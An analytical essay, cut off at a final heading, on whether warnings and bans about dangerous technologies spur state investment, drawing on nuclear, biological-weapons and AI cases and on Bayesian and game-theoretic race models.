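# Does publicly framing a technology as dangerous spur state investment in it?

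## The question and how it can be tested

People who warn that a technology is dangerous usually want less of it. A recurring objection is that these warnings lead governments to invest in the technology, because officials hear that it is powerful and conclude that they must have it. Critics have raised this objection about nuclear and biological weapons and, since about 2014, about artificial intelligence (AI).

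The claim is that danger framing spurs competitive state investment. Danger framing is public speech that presents a technology mainly as a threat, whoever speaks and for whatever purpose. The claim also covers restrictions, meaning laws, treaties, moratoria and export controls that limit a technology. Competitive state investment is public money or effort that goes into a technology because a rival has it or may get it. Testing the claim requires comparing what the state spent with what it would have spent without any warnings or restrictions, and nobody can observe the second amount directly.

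### Terms from arms control

An arms race is a contest in which states build up their weapons because their rivals do. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on superintelligent AI, explains that new arms could give a state more power relative to its adversary, so the adversary has to keep pace to avoid falling behind. The term fits weapons better than whole technologies. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI has broad applications and is not a specific weapon system, though they accept that a race in military AI could be part of it. AI is dual use, meaning it serves both civilian and military ends.

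Arms races can start between states that want only to be safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, by the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), describes this security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure. In his example, Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a fleet inevitably threatened any country with a coast, trade or colonies. When Germany built a powerful navy before the First World War, Britain in turn saw it as an offensive weapon aimed at Britain.

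Two treaties come up repeatedly. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) bars most states from acquiring nuclear weapons and lets five (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) keep theirs pending complete disarmament. It entered into force in 1970, and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Treaty on the Non-proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* puts the number of parties at 191. Parties can withdraw. In November 2026 Iran's Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the Supreme Leader, asked the authorities to study withdrawal, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran* (2026), but Iran was still a party at that point. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids its parties to develop, produce or stockpile biological and toxin weapons.

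### Backfire or restraint

On what might be called the backfire view, warning about a dangerous technology advertises it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, described the general form of this problem as an attention hazard, the added risk from drawing notice to a potent idea, even one already known. An adversary has to search among a vast number of ways to do harm, and the search gets much shorter if the defenders' public debate is all about viral attack. Concealment can backfire too, since an adversary who notices it may infer that the secret is valuable and try harder to uncover it. Bostrom presented these harms as possibilities, declined to estimate how common or serious they are, and hoped that studying grave risks reduces them on balance. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, made the stronger claim that a US government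 convinced of AI's danger would fund military research instead of halting the field.

The fullest case for the restraint view comes from the history of the nuclear disarmament movement. In *The Power of Protest*, Lawrence Wittner (2004) credited that movement for the fact that no state has attacked another with nuclear weapons since 1945 and that few have built them. In his account, governments at first treated the bomb as a useful addition to their arsenals, but public alarm then made that attitude politically damaging. Some of his evidence comes from officials' complaints, such as President Eisenhower's protest that nuclear testing was "not evil" but that people had come to believe it was. The United States and Britain nonetheless stopped testing after the Soviet Union did so in 1958.

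In *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, the political scientist Nina Tannenwald (2005) describes a nuclear taboo, a shared belief that using nuclear weapons first is unacceptable. Campaigners, the United Nations and non-nuclear states pressed for it, but the US government long resisted because it wanted to keep the right to rely on the weapons. That resistance is her main argument against the idea that the taboo simply served the powerful.

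This evidence does not directly answer the question about investment, because the taboo covers use. Tannenwald notes that it does not entirely prohibit states from acquiring the weapons or openly preparing to use them, so a government can regard a bomb as practically unusable and keep paying for it. Much of Wittner's record, such as the non-use of the bomb in Vietnam, also does not concern budgets. The depth of the stigma is in doubt too. *Atomic Aversion*, a survey experiment, found that the American public has only a weak aversion to nuclear use and judges it largely by military utility.

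Wittner concedes that appeals to fear can backfire, because hawks can use the same fear to argue for more weapons. He recommends that campaigners pair their warnings with a practical alternative, such as an arms control agreement. If he is right, both mechanisms exist, and the two views disagree about which one dominates and under what conditions.

### Which warning, and who hears it

Arguments on this subject often run together four different acts.

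A public warning reaches everyone, including rivals. A private warning to a government, such as Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb, reaches only a few officials, and rivals can't learn from it unless it leaks. If a private letter leads to a weapons programme, that is good evidence about the effect of fear inside a government, but not about the effect of public warnings.

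Restrictions can similarly bind the state that adopts them or withhold something from others. The US Congress restricted its own country in 1992 when it halted underground nuclear tests for nine months. Under Article I of the NPT, reprinted in the IAEA Bulletin's *Text of the NPT* (1985), the nuclear-weapon states undertake not to transfer such weapons to anyone. Export controls on computer chips also withhold a technology from others. A government would probably react differently to a rival that restricts itself than to a supplier that cuts it off.

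Real cases combine danger framing with restriction. The preamble to the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), cites the devastation that a nuclear war would bring upon all mankind as a reason for the treaty. Because the same document also contains the restrictions, a state that responds to it may be responding to either the framing or the restrictions.

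The speaker's own state and its rivals can also respond to a warning in opposite ways. Scientists might persuade their own parliament to cut a programme while a foreign general staff takes the same testimony as proof that the programme was worth having. Bostrom's mechanism concerns adversaries, whereas Landau-Taylor's prediction concerns the government at home, so evidence for one gives little support to the other. A rival also doesn't always respond by building the technology. According to Wittner, the Soviet halt to nuclear testing in 1958 made it harder for Washington to continue its own tests.

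### Why cause is hard to show

The properties that make people warn about a technology often make armies want it too. A bomb's power to destroy a city, for example, both alarms scientists and appeals to generals. Tannenwald finds both temptation and dread in the internal deliberations of almost every country that has considered nuclear weapons. Warnings and spending would therefore tend to rise together even if neither affected the other.

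Rhetoric can also follow investment. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) observed in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that the rhetoric of an AI race reflected real shifts in strategy, including China's announcement of its ambitions for global leadership. In that case, the speeches partly describe investment already under way.

Some speakers gain from the alarm they raise. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that US officials and AI firms use national-security rhetoric strategically, to keep regulation light. The danger they point to is a Chinese lead rather than the technology itself, but critics of the industry make a parallel charge about warnings that the technology is dangerous. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* juxtaposes warnings from Anthropic, an AI developer, with the tens of billions of dollars it takes in. In *How “existential risk”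 became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasts tobacco companies, which sowed doubt about harm, with AI firms, which flood the debate with possible future harms. These are polemics, and they concern companies more than states. Still, if promoters of a technology issue some of the warnings to win funding, a later rise in funding shows that their campaign worked, not that a sincere warning backfired.

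Secrecy makes the question harder to test. Governments hide much of their weapons spending, and when a technology also has civilian uses, they can hide it in civilian budgets. Historians may learn of a programme decades late and know only roughly when it started, so a warning from around the same time can look like the cause even if the programme came first.

The cases that people remember are also a poor sample. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas pointed out that people remember dangerous new weapons and failures of arms control far better than technologies that nobody built. By his count, states undertook or considered some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned the majority, so looking only at the states that got the bomb leaves out most of the cases. The motives for stopping are also easy to misread, because a technology that a government abandoned out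 of caution can look in hindsight like one that would never have worked. But Maas's list of abandoned technologies also includes projects that ended because of cost or bureaucratic infighting, and those are not evidence that warnings worked.

### Four tests

Four questions help to sort the cases:

1. Did the warning come before the decision?
2. Do documents from the time name the warning as a reason?
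3. Did spending change against its earlier trend?
4. What did a comparable state without the warning do?

Timing is the easiest evidence to check and the weakest. It can rule out a warning that came after the decision to invest, but a warning that came before is only one of many earlier events that could have prompted the decision.

Documents are better evidence, especially papers that officials wrote for each other before they decided. Tannenwald's method, process tracing, relies on such papers. The researcher follows a decision step by step and looks for when each supposed cause entered. In the papers, the cause may well turn out to be something other than a warning. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author worked out what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia built, and if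 both did, and recommended building. He never considered what would happen if neither did. Rivalry with Russia was plainly the reason to spend, and the argument did not depend on calling railways dangerous.

Public statements deserve more suspicion. In the early 1980s President Reagan endorsed the "zero option", a proposal to remove all intermediate-range nuclear missiles from Europe, and Wittner counts this among the effects of protest. At a discussion of Wittner's later work, summarised in the Wilson Center's *Confronting the Bomb*, the retired US arms control negotiator Stan Riveles said the administration had expected Moscow to refuse and made the offer to win public support for deploying its own missiles. Protest mattered in both accounts, but in Riveles's its first effect was to make the administration better at promoting the weapons to the public.

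The trend matters because budgets for a promising technology often grow every year anyway. Where no figures survive, predictions from the time can serve as a rough substitute. Tannenwald quotes Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, who expected in 1956 that the whole world would come to accept the use of nuclear weapons. It did not, which suggests that something intervened, but we can't tell from his prediction what it was.

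An invented case shows how the tests work together. Over four years, Norvia spends 100, 110, 121 and 133 million crowns developing an unmanned submarine. In January of the fifth year, a group of scientists publishes an open letter calling the submarine a menace to all shipping. In June, parliament votes 200 million crowns for the project. The newspapers conclude that the letter backfired and raised spending by 67 million crowns, or 50%.

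Sudland is a country of similar size with the same hostile neighbour and, up to that point, the same submarine budget. No scientists there have issued a warning.

| Million crowns | Year 4 | Year 5 on the old trend | Year 5 as planned before the letter | Year 5 as voted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norvia | 133 | 146 | 170 | 200 |
| Sudland | 133 | 146 | 170 | 190 |

Norvia's budget had been growing by a tenth a year and would have reached 146 million anyway, which leaves 54 million to explain. Cabinet minutes show that ministers had settled on 170 million the previous October, three months before the letter, which accounts for another 24 million and leaves 30 million. In the paper requesting this last sum, the defence minister cites an intelligence report that the neighbour has tested a submarine of its own, and adds that the scientists' letter confirms what such a craft could do. The file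 alone doesn't show how much of the money was due to each reason, but Sudland received the same intelligence report and added 20 million to its plan. Subtracting that amount from Norvia's 30 million leaves about 10 million for the letter, which is a real effect but roughly a seventh of what the newspapers claimed.

Suppose instead that Norvia's parliament had voted 140 million. The letter may well have lowered investment in that case, because 140 million is below the old trend and 30 million below the plan. But spending would still have risen by 7 million, so a hasty critic could have concluded that the warning failed.

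Norvia's scientists published their letter, so Sudland's ministers could have read it too. If it frightened them into spending more, it caused part of Sudland's extra 20 million, and the estimate of 10 million is too low. Public warnings nearly always have this problem, because the states most like the one under study tend to hear them too. The comparison is more reliable where secrecy or censorship kept the warning inside one country, or where the warning was made privately.

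## Warnings and bans as evidence that a weapon works

Sudland's ministers might also have concluded from the scientists' letter that the submarine probably worked and deserved more money, since people who understood submarines were worried enough to campaign against it. They could have reasoned this way without fearing Norvia.

A government often doesn't know whether a weapon would work, and finding out is expensive. If well-informed people warn against the weapon, or other states negotiate a ban on it, the government may decide the weapon is more promising than it had thought, because people rarely go to such trouble over something useless. It may then spend more on the weapon.

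Treating a ban as evidence that a weapon works is close to what Bostrom called an attention hazard, but it involves changing one's mind about the weapon, whereas an attention hazard requires only learning where to look. Bostrom's nearest example is the demonstration of a nuclear bomb. Once one state has exploded a bomb, others know that it is possible and are more likely to try. A ban is much weaker evidence than an explosion, because it shows only that other people are worried.

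### How much a ban should change an estimate

Suppose a general staff gives a new weapon a 10% chance of working. It also believes that diplomats would negotiate a ban with probability 0.6 if the weapon works and 0.2 if it doesn't. Diplomats then do negotiate one. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the new estimate:

(0.10 × 0.6) / (0.10 × 0.6 + 0.90 × 0.2) = 0.06 / 0.24 = 25%

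In a thousand such cases, 100 weapons would work and 900 would fail. Diplomats would ban 60 of the weapons that work and 180 of those that fail, so 60 of the 240 banned weapons, or 25%, would work.

The staff learns nothing from a ban if diplomats are equally likely to ban weapons that work and weapons that don't. A ban can also lower the staff's estimate that the weapon works, because armies give up useless weapons more readily than useful ones. Generals who accept a ban without objecting may think the weapon is useless. If the two probabilities are swapped, the estimate drops from 10% to under 4%.

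A ban should have the largest effect on governments that take a weapon seriously but haven't tested it. With the original probabilities, a government that was undecided at 50% becomes 75% sure that the weapon works, while one that was already 90% sure after running its own trials rises only to 96%.

Believing that a weapon would work isn't enough reason to fund it. Suppose the programme costs 10 million crowns and a working weapon would be worth 60 million. If the staff sees a 10% chance of success, the expected return is 6 million, and it declines. If a ban raises its estimate to 25%, the expected return is 15 million, and it goes ahead. But the ban also makes the weapon less valuable, because using it may now bring retaliation or lose the state its allies. If the value falls to 36 million, the expected return is 9 million, and the staff declines despite its greater confidence that the weapon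 would work.

A warning's value as evidence also depends on who gives it. The national security analyst Peter Bergen, writing in CTC Sentinel (2026), regards most past alarm about terrorists with weapons of mass destruction as hype. He takes the current warnings about AI and engineered pathogens more seriously because they come from leaders of the AI industry rather than politicians. His inference is sound only if industry leaders are unlikely to raise the alarm about something harmless. Critics such as Kayser-Bril, who think the alarm serves the companies, would dispute that.

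### Ishii and the Geneva Protocol

The best-known case concerns Shiro Ishii, a Japanese army doctor. He founded and led Unit 731, the secret organisation that developed biological weapons in occupied Manchuria and killed prisoners in experiments. The Geneva Protocol, signed in June 1925, prohibited the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war. According to a widely repeated story, Ishii concluded from the ban that germ weapons must be powerful, and then persuaded the army to develop them.

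*Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025), a review in a microbiology journal, tells this story as fact. In its version, Ishii read the Japanese delegation's report on the Protocol and asked why states would have prohibited such weapons if they had no potential. The review neither quotes that report nor cites a source for the claim at that point. Tsuneishi Keiichi, a historian of science who has studied the unit for decades, is more careful. In *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program* (2005), he writes only that "it is said" that the signing of the Protocol first convinced Ishii.

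Neither account cites a document from the time in which Ishii makes the argument or a senior officer accepts it. The oldest official document on Unit 731 that Tsuneishi knew of is an April 1936 memo about establishing and enlarging the unit, written eleven years after the Protocol. The story could still be true. But if it came from Ishii himself, he had a motive to tell it, because he spent years lobbying for money and the international ban on his weapon made a good sales pitch.

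Even if the ban convinced Ishii, it didn't convince the army in 1925. The army approved his first laboratory, in Tokyo, only in 1932, and by then he had several other arguments. He had spent two years touring research facilities in Europe and the United States. According to the 2025 review, he came to believe that Japan would fall behind other states without its own programme. Pacific Atrocities Education's *Imperial Japan's Chemical Warfare Development Program*, an educational group's account, adds that he promoted bacteria as cheaper than conventional arms. He also wanted to raise the standing of army doctors by having them supply a powerful weapon.

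Japan's seizure of Manchuria in 1931 probably mattered more than any of these arguments. Tsuneishi explains that Ishii considered experiments on people essential to producing weapons quickly, and the occupied territory gave him a place to carry them out in secret. The experiments began there in the autumn of 1933.

Not all of the later growth was for weapons, either. By the end of 1939 Ishii's network had a staff of 10,045, but its units also purified water for the troops in China. Ishii had invented a portable filter that won him further support among army leaders, and the army adopted it as standard equipment in 1938. The size of the network therefore overstates Japan's spending on germ weapons.

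Other governments knew about the same ban, but most were slow to pursue biological weapons. The Soviet Union set up a formal programme in 1925. Britain created its Microbiological Warfare Committee in 1936, after intelligence reports that Germany was developing such weapons, and the United States waited until 1943. Germany ratified the Protocol in 1929 and never made biological weapons a priority. If the ban had been strong evidence that the weapons worked, more of these states should have reacted to it sooner. At most, the ban explains why Ishii chose germs, but not why the Japanese army agreed to pay for them in 1932.

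### What the ban actually revealed

Ishii's supposed inference was also poor, given how germ weapons got into the treaty. Zanders's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* traces the negotiations from the first League of Nations discussions. The American delegation came to Geneva with a proposal about poison gas. Poland asked for the same rules to cover bacteriological weapons, and nobody objected. The drafting committee later left these weapons out, and the Polish general Kazimierz Sosnkowski had to ask for them to be restored. The American delegate, Theodore Burton, had no instructions on the subject, but he called such warfare revolting and accepted the addition immediately.

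Delegates who agree this easily would probably have banned the weapon whether or not it worked. The two probabilities in the calculation above were therefore close together, and the ban should hardly have changed anyone's estimate of whether the weapon worked.

Better evidence suggested that germ weapons would have little military value. In 1923 and 1924 a League of Nations committee consulted bacteriologists from Brussels, Boston, Copenhagen and Breslau. The bacteriologists had difficulty imagining a military use for epidemic disease, because nobody could measure or confine its spread, and an outbreak might cross borders and continue after the war ended. The committee concluded that germ weapons could not paralyse an enemy's defences, though it added that scientific progress might one day make them formidable. The League never officially released the committee's report.

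Sosnkowski's speech, by contrast, is in the published proceedings of the conference. To persuade the delegates to restore the ban, he described a weapon that states could produce "more easily, more cheaply and with absolute secrecy" than gas, and that would spread on its own from a small beginning. A general staff could have used much of that speech to justify a programme. If the Japanese delegation reported home on the debate and Ishii read its report, Sosnkowski's arguments may have impressed him more than the treaty did. This is a guess, but it fits Ishii's later argument about cheapness.

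Lord Robert Cecil, a British politician and one of the League's main architects, had tried to avoid giving such help. He wanted the public to know what new chemical and bacteriological weapons might do, but he asked the committee to describe only the results of using them and leave out the technical methods. Cecil was guarding against what Bostrom calls a data hazard, the risk from specific information such as a blueprint. His precaution does not protect against an observer who reasons as Ishii is supposed to have done, because that observer needs to know only that informed people are alarmed.

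The Protocol also did little to discourage research. As Zanders points out, it restricted the use of the weapons but left states free to develop, produce and stockpile them. Many governments also reserved the right to retaliate in kind. Japan signed in 1925 but did not ratify until 1970. Ishii's superiors could therefore take the treaty as a sign that the weapon was powerful while facing almost no legal obstacle to research. A ban on development, like the one in the Biological Weapons Convention, at least creates such an obstacle, although the Soviet Union ignored that ban.

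Experience eventually supported the League's bacteriologists. In February 1941 Ishii told his superior that spreading disease deliberately was harder than he had thought. A captured Japanese medic said that during an offensive in Zhejiang province the following year, Japanese troops entered an area their own side had contaminated and suffered more than 10,000 casualties, including over 1,700 deaths. Tsuneishi reports that the general staff then lost all confidence in the weapon. The army still didn't close the programme, and Ishii's organisation kept looking for a safer way to deliver germs until the end of the war. By then an estimated 3,000 prisoners had died at its main site alone, and its attacks had also killed Chinese civilians.

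### Zawahiri's message

Much better documentary evidence comes from al-Qaeda. On 15 April 1999, Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote to Muhammad Atif, al-Qaeda's military chief, about biological and chemical weapons. "We only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them," he wrote, by repeatedly voicing concern that people could make them simply from easily available materials. The message was among the files on two computers that Alan Cullison of the *Wall Street Journal* bought in Kabul after the American-led attack on Afghanistan in 2001. The seller said that thieves had taken the computers from Atif's office. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna quote the message at length in an article for the Combating Terrorism Center.

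This case passes two tests that the Ishii story fails or barely meets. Zawahiri gave his reason privately, to a colleague he did not need to persuade, a month before the programme began. The warnings he had in mind also specifically claimed that the weapons were easy to make. Pita and Gunaratna suggest that one source was William Cohen, the US Secretary of Defense. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same quantity of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population.

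Even here the warnings may not have come first. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, dated al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. The structure al-Qaeda adopted in the early 1990s, well before Cohen's broadcast, already included a committee for such weapons. The group seems to have already wanted some weapon of mass destruction, and the Western warnings then directed its attention to germs, an example of what Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

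The programme had a starting budget of only $2,000 to $4,000. Al-Qaeda was not a state, and it had no treasury to draw on and no rival's laboratory to match. The programme's first scientist complained of a lack of money and never obtained a dangerous strain, and Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor was still at work when the war forced al-Qaeda to abandon its laboratory in Kandahar. The message shows that officials' alarm can draw someone's attention to a weapon, but it is weak evidence about how alarm affects a national budget.

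The attention may also have done less harm than it seems, because a warning helps an adversary only if it points to a weapon he can use. Bergen notes in CTC Sentinel that Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and access to hundreds of millions of dollars, yet killed only 13 people in the subway attack. A single gunman in Orlando killed 49 in 2016. Cohen's warning with the sugar bag may have led al-Qaeda to waste time on a project that didn't work. But it would be rash to count on such luck, and Bergen expects AI and synthetic biology to make these weapons easier to build.

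### Alarm about weapons that weren't there

When a feared weapon turns out to be real and powerful, it is hard to tell whether a government was responding to the fear or to the weapon itself. Mistaken alarms make the effect of fear easier to identify, because no such weapon existed.

Britain's 1936 committee is close to such a case. According to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, the intelligence reports about German germ weapons led Sir Maurice Hankey, the Cabinet Secretary, to press for British research. The work began as defence and became more offensive once war broke out in 1939. The review describes a German effort that had taken shape by the early 1940s, was much smaller than Britain's, and had no central direction. Britain spent money because it believed in a German programme, but the real one could hardly have justified so much concern. However, the reports were secret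 and concerned a rival's plans, so the case is not evidence about public warnings.

The clearest mistaken alarm led the US to invade Iraq in 2003. The US government feared that Saddam Hussein would give weapons of mass destruction to al-Qaeda, but he had none. Bergen traces the mistake partly to the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in October 2001. The letters contained Islamist slogans and looked like proof that terrorists already had such weapons, but the FBI eventually concluded that an American government scientist had sent them. A state that fears a weapon can spend enormous sums on attacking its supposed owner instead of building one itself.

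Public alarm about a weapon can even make it worthwhile to pretend to have it. In November 2001 Osama bin Laden told a Pakistani journalist that al-Qaeda had chemical and nuclear weapons as a deterrent. He lost nothing by making the claim, and American officials were already inclined to believe it.

### The cobalt bomb

The physicist Leo Szilard tried both secrecy and public warning. He patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and asked the British War Office to keep the patent secret so that Germany could not use it. After the discovery of fission in 1938, he urged other physicists to withhold their results, with limited success. On 26 February 1950, he described on a radio programme what became known as the cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon that would produce as much lasting fallout as possible and might end human life. He wanted listeners to understand where nuclear technology was heading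 and wasn't proposing that anyone build the bomb.

Nobody is known to have suggested a cobalt bomb before Szilard, which makes his case a purer example of the hazard than Ishii's or Zawahiri's. The US Air Force reportedly asked for weapons of this general type afterwards and had them seriously investigated. The evidence for this is thin and doesn't establish that Szilard's broadcast was the reason, since weapons scientists already studying fallout could have had the same idea. No state is known to have deployed a cobalt bomb.

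Szilard had warned about how much harm the bomb could do, but that didn't mean an army would want it. An air force planner could believe the whole broadcast and still see no use for a weapon that might kill his own population along with the enemy's.

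## Why a danger shared by all may not deter a rival

A country that refuses to build a cobalt bomb is still exposed to the fallout if a rival builds and uses one. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when such a danger deters a state.

### Two states and one danger

Suppose Norvia and its hostile neighbour each decide whether to build a new technology, without knowing what the other will do. If only one builds, it gains an advantage worth V and the other loses L. If both build, neither gains an advantage. If either or both build, there is a probability p of a disaster that does harm D to each state, whether or not it built. If neither builds, each gets zero.

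If Norvia expects its neighbour to build, it can expect to lose pD (the probability of disaster times the harm it would do) by building too, and pD + L by holding back. Building is therefore better by L, however terrible the disaster would be. If Norvia expects its neighbour to hold back, building brings V − pD and holding back brings zero, so holding back is better once pD exceeds V.

The table gives Norvia's expected payoffs with D = 100.

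| | p = 5%, V = L = 10 | p = 20%, V = L = 10 | p = 20%, V = L = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norvia builds alone | 5 | −10 | 5 |
| Both build | −5 | −20 | −20 |
| Only the neighbour builds | −15 | −30 | −45 |
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the perceived danger is 5%, each state does better by building, whatever the other does. Both therefore build and get −5, though both would prefer 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, it becomes an assurance game, in which each state prefers to do what the other does. Mutual restraint is then stable, because a state that started building would go from 0 to −10. But a race is also stable, because a state that stopped would go from −20 to −30. A warning that raises the perceived danger from 5% to 20% therefore makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

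Recent work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most tasks, reaches similar conclusions. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that choose between a normal and an accelerated programme. Once the perceived costs exceed the first-mover advantage, the countries may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. *The Manhattan Trap* calls the race to superintelligent AI a trust dilemma for much the same reason. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, assumes that the winner gets the prize only if no disaster happens. If disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, the game changes at a 10% risk of disaster, and if it is 99 times as bad, at 1%.

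The essay also points out that this switching point doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race. The same is true of Norvia's game, since L doesn't appear in the condition that pD exceeds V. But L does affect how much doubt about the neighbour Norvia can tolerate. If Norvia thinks its neighbour will build with probability r, holding back is better only if

(1 − r)(pD − V) > rL

At p = 20% and V = L = 10, Norvia holds back if it thinks its neighbour is less than 50% likely to build. If L rises to 30, that threshold falls to 25%. Fear of falling behind can therefore end restraint even while the game remains an assurance game. A greater danger favours restraint. At p = 40% and L = 10, the threshold is 75%.

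The neighbour has to believe the warning too. If Norvia's ministers accept a figure of 20% but the neighbour's generals still think it is 5%, the neighbour will build regardless. Norvia knows this and builds as well, even though its ministers believe the warning. Abraham and colleagues therefore want any coordination to rest on common knowledge of the risks, meaning that each side knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on.

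A warning can also make a technology seem more valuable, as the Geneva Protocol supposedly did for Ishii. In the last column of the table, both general staffs conclude that the technology is 20% likely to cause a disaster but also worth 25 rather than 10. Building alone again brings 5, so each side does better by building whatever the other does. The chance of disaster would have to exceed 25% before restraint became stable.

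### Fear and reluctance in Richardson's equation

Norvia's game has only two choices, so it can't show how much a state would spend. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist who studied the causes of war, described gradual build-ups with an equation:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

Here x is a state's own level of arms, y is its rival's, and dx/dt is the rate at which x grows. The coefficient k measures fear, or how strongly the state reacts to its rival's arms. The coefficient a measures reluctance, or how strongly the burden of its own arms holds it back. The constant g stands for grievances and ambitions that would make the state arm even against an unarmed rival. The rival's arms follow the same kind of equation with x and y swapped.

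If the two states are alike and reluctance (a) is stronger than fear (k), both settle at g/(a − k). With a = 0.5, k = 0.3 and g = 10, each settles at 50. If fear is at least as strong as reluctance, both build up without limit.

A warning about the technology could change either coefficient or both. If it makes both states more afraid of each other and raises k to 0.4, each settles at 100. If it makes them more reluctant to own the weapon and raises a to 0.7, each settles at 25. If it raises both coefficients by 0.1, each stays at 50, and a historian who looked only at the totals would wrongly conclude that the warning had no effect.

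Richardson's equation gives a more hopeful prediction than the two-state game when only one side hears a warning. If only Norvia's reluctance rises to 0.7, Norvia's arms settle at about 31 and its neighbour's fall from 50 to about 38. The neighbour arms less because it sees fewer weapons across the border. In the two-state game, the neighbour may instead see Norvia's restraint as a chance to win V. Wittner's claim that the Soviet test halt of 1958 made it harder for Washington to keep testing fits Richardson's equation better, though public opinion was also part of the reason.

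The states in Richardson's model react mechanically, without considering what they gain. He presented the equation as a description of what would happen if people did not stop to think. Newer models assume that states or firms do weigh their gains, and some still race.

### Deploying at an expected loss

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, applies the cancelling disaster term to the final stage of an AGI race. Two states each decide when to deploy, and longer safety research makes a deployment more likely to be safe. The first to deploy pays a cost I. If its system is safe, it wins V and the other state gets little or nothing. If the system is unsafe, both lose D.

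Let π be the probability that the system is safe, and suppose the loser gets no share of the prize. The leader's expected payoff is πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the follower's is −(1 − π)D. Both include the same expected loss, (1 − π)D, so leading is better than following whenever πV exceeds I, regardless of the size of D.

Suppose deploying a technology requires an investment of 10, with an 80% chance of winning a prize and a 20% chance of a disaster that does 100 in damage to every state. A state will deploy once the prize exceeds 12.5, even though its expected payoff is positive only above 37.5. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". If the prize is 20, the leader expects to lose 14 by deploying, but it deploys anyway because it would expect to lose 20 if a rival deployed first.

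If D doubles to 200, the top of the region rises from 37.5 to 62.5 and the bottom stays at 12.5. States deploy at 12.5 whatever the size of D. A larger D only means that more of those deployments have a negative expected payoff, not that a warning speeds up the race.

Tan's remedies change the payoffs rather than the beliefs. One guarantees the loser a share of the prize. In the example with D = 100, a 40% share would raise the deployment threshold to 62.5, the point at which the two states together expect to gain.

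The shared danger cancels out only when leading is compared with following. Mutual restraint, which is worth zero in Norvia's game, isn't one of the options. Tan defends leaving it out by assuming that the race is already under way and that the rival will keep accelerating. Abraham and colleagues instead study whether to race at all. They disagree about whether two governments can still stop, and neither set of equations can settle that.

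In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two competing firms that can stop partway, and they suggest that the model may also apply to states. Each firm advances its technology until it stops for good, then keeps earning money from what it has built. The risk of disaster ends only when both have stopped. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, greater danger shortens the race. With the values from one of their examples, doubling the initial hazard from 0.2 to 0.4 moves the latest possible stopping point from about 3.5 to 1.7 units of time.

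This may not hold if firms are slow to detect that a rival has stopped. The firm that stops first falls behind while its rival carries on unaware, so it may be better off never stopping. Racing until disaster can then be a stable outcome. In a version of the model where each firm suspects that the other may never stop, every stable outcome ends in disaster if trust is low enough. A warning may therefore do more to slow a race if the rivals can inspect each other.

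### Firms that warn and race

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also models a race between firms. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of what the paper calls doom. When the industry's resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed, and AGI is more dangerous if it arrives. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do more harm than good.

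Dziuda explained why in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school. A catastrophe would affect the firms whether or not they were in the market, so they "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". The harm cancels out of their decision, as it does in Norvia's game. This also offers a less cynical explanation than Kayser-Bril's for why AI executives warn about their own product while spending billions on it. They may sincerely want everyone to slow down but see no benefit in doing so alone.

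In this model, each firm partly controls the danger by choosing how much to spend on safety. If one firm can credibly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down as well. A government project that puts safety before speed could also make private firms more cautious. An alarmed state might therefore spend more on AI and reduce the danger, so a larger budget doesn't always mean that a warning backfired.

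The effect of adding competitors is less certain. *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025) presents an earlier model in which players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens them all if it crosses an unknown threshold. The danger arises from competition between at least two players, but adding more makes them less reckless. Only the most reckless player determines which levels of activity can be stable. If states behaved this way, a warning would have to persuade the most reckless government, because persuading the cautious ones would achieve very little.

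Firms are also subject to governments that can tax, merge or regulate them, whereas states have no such authority above them. States could have the same reason to race at an expected loss, but most of the remedies would require a treaty.

### What rivals know about each other

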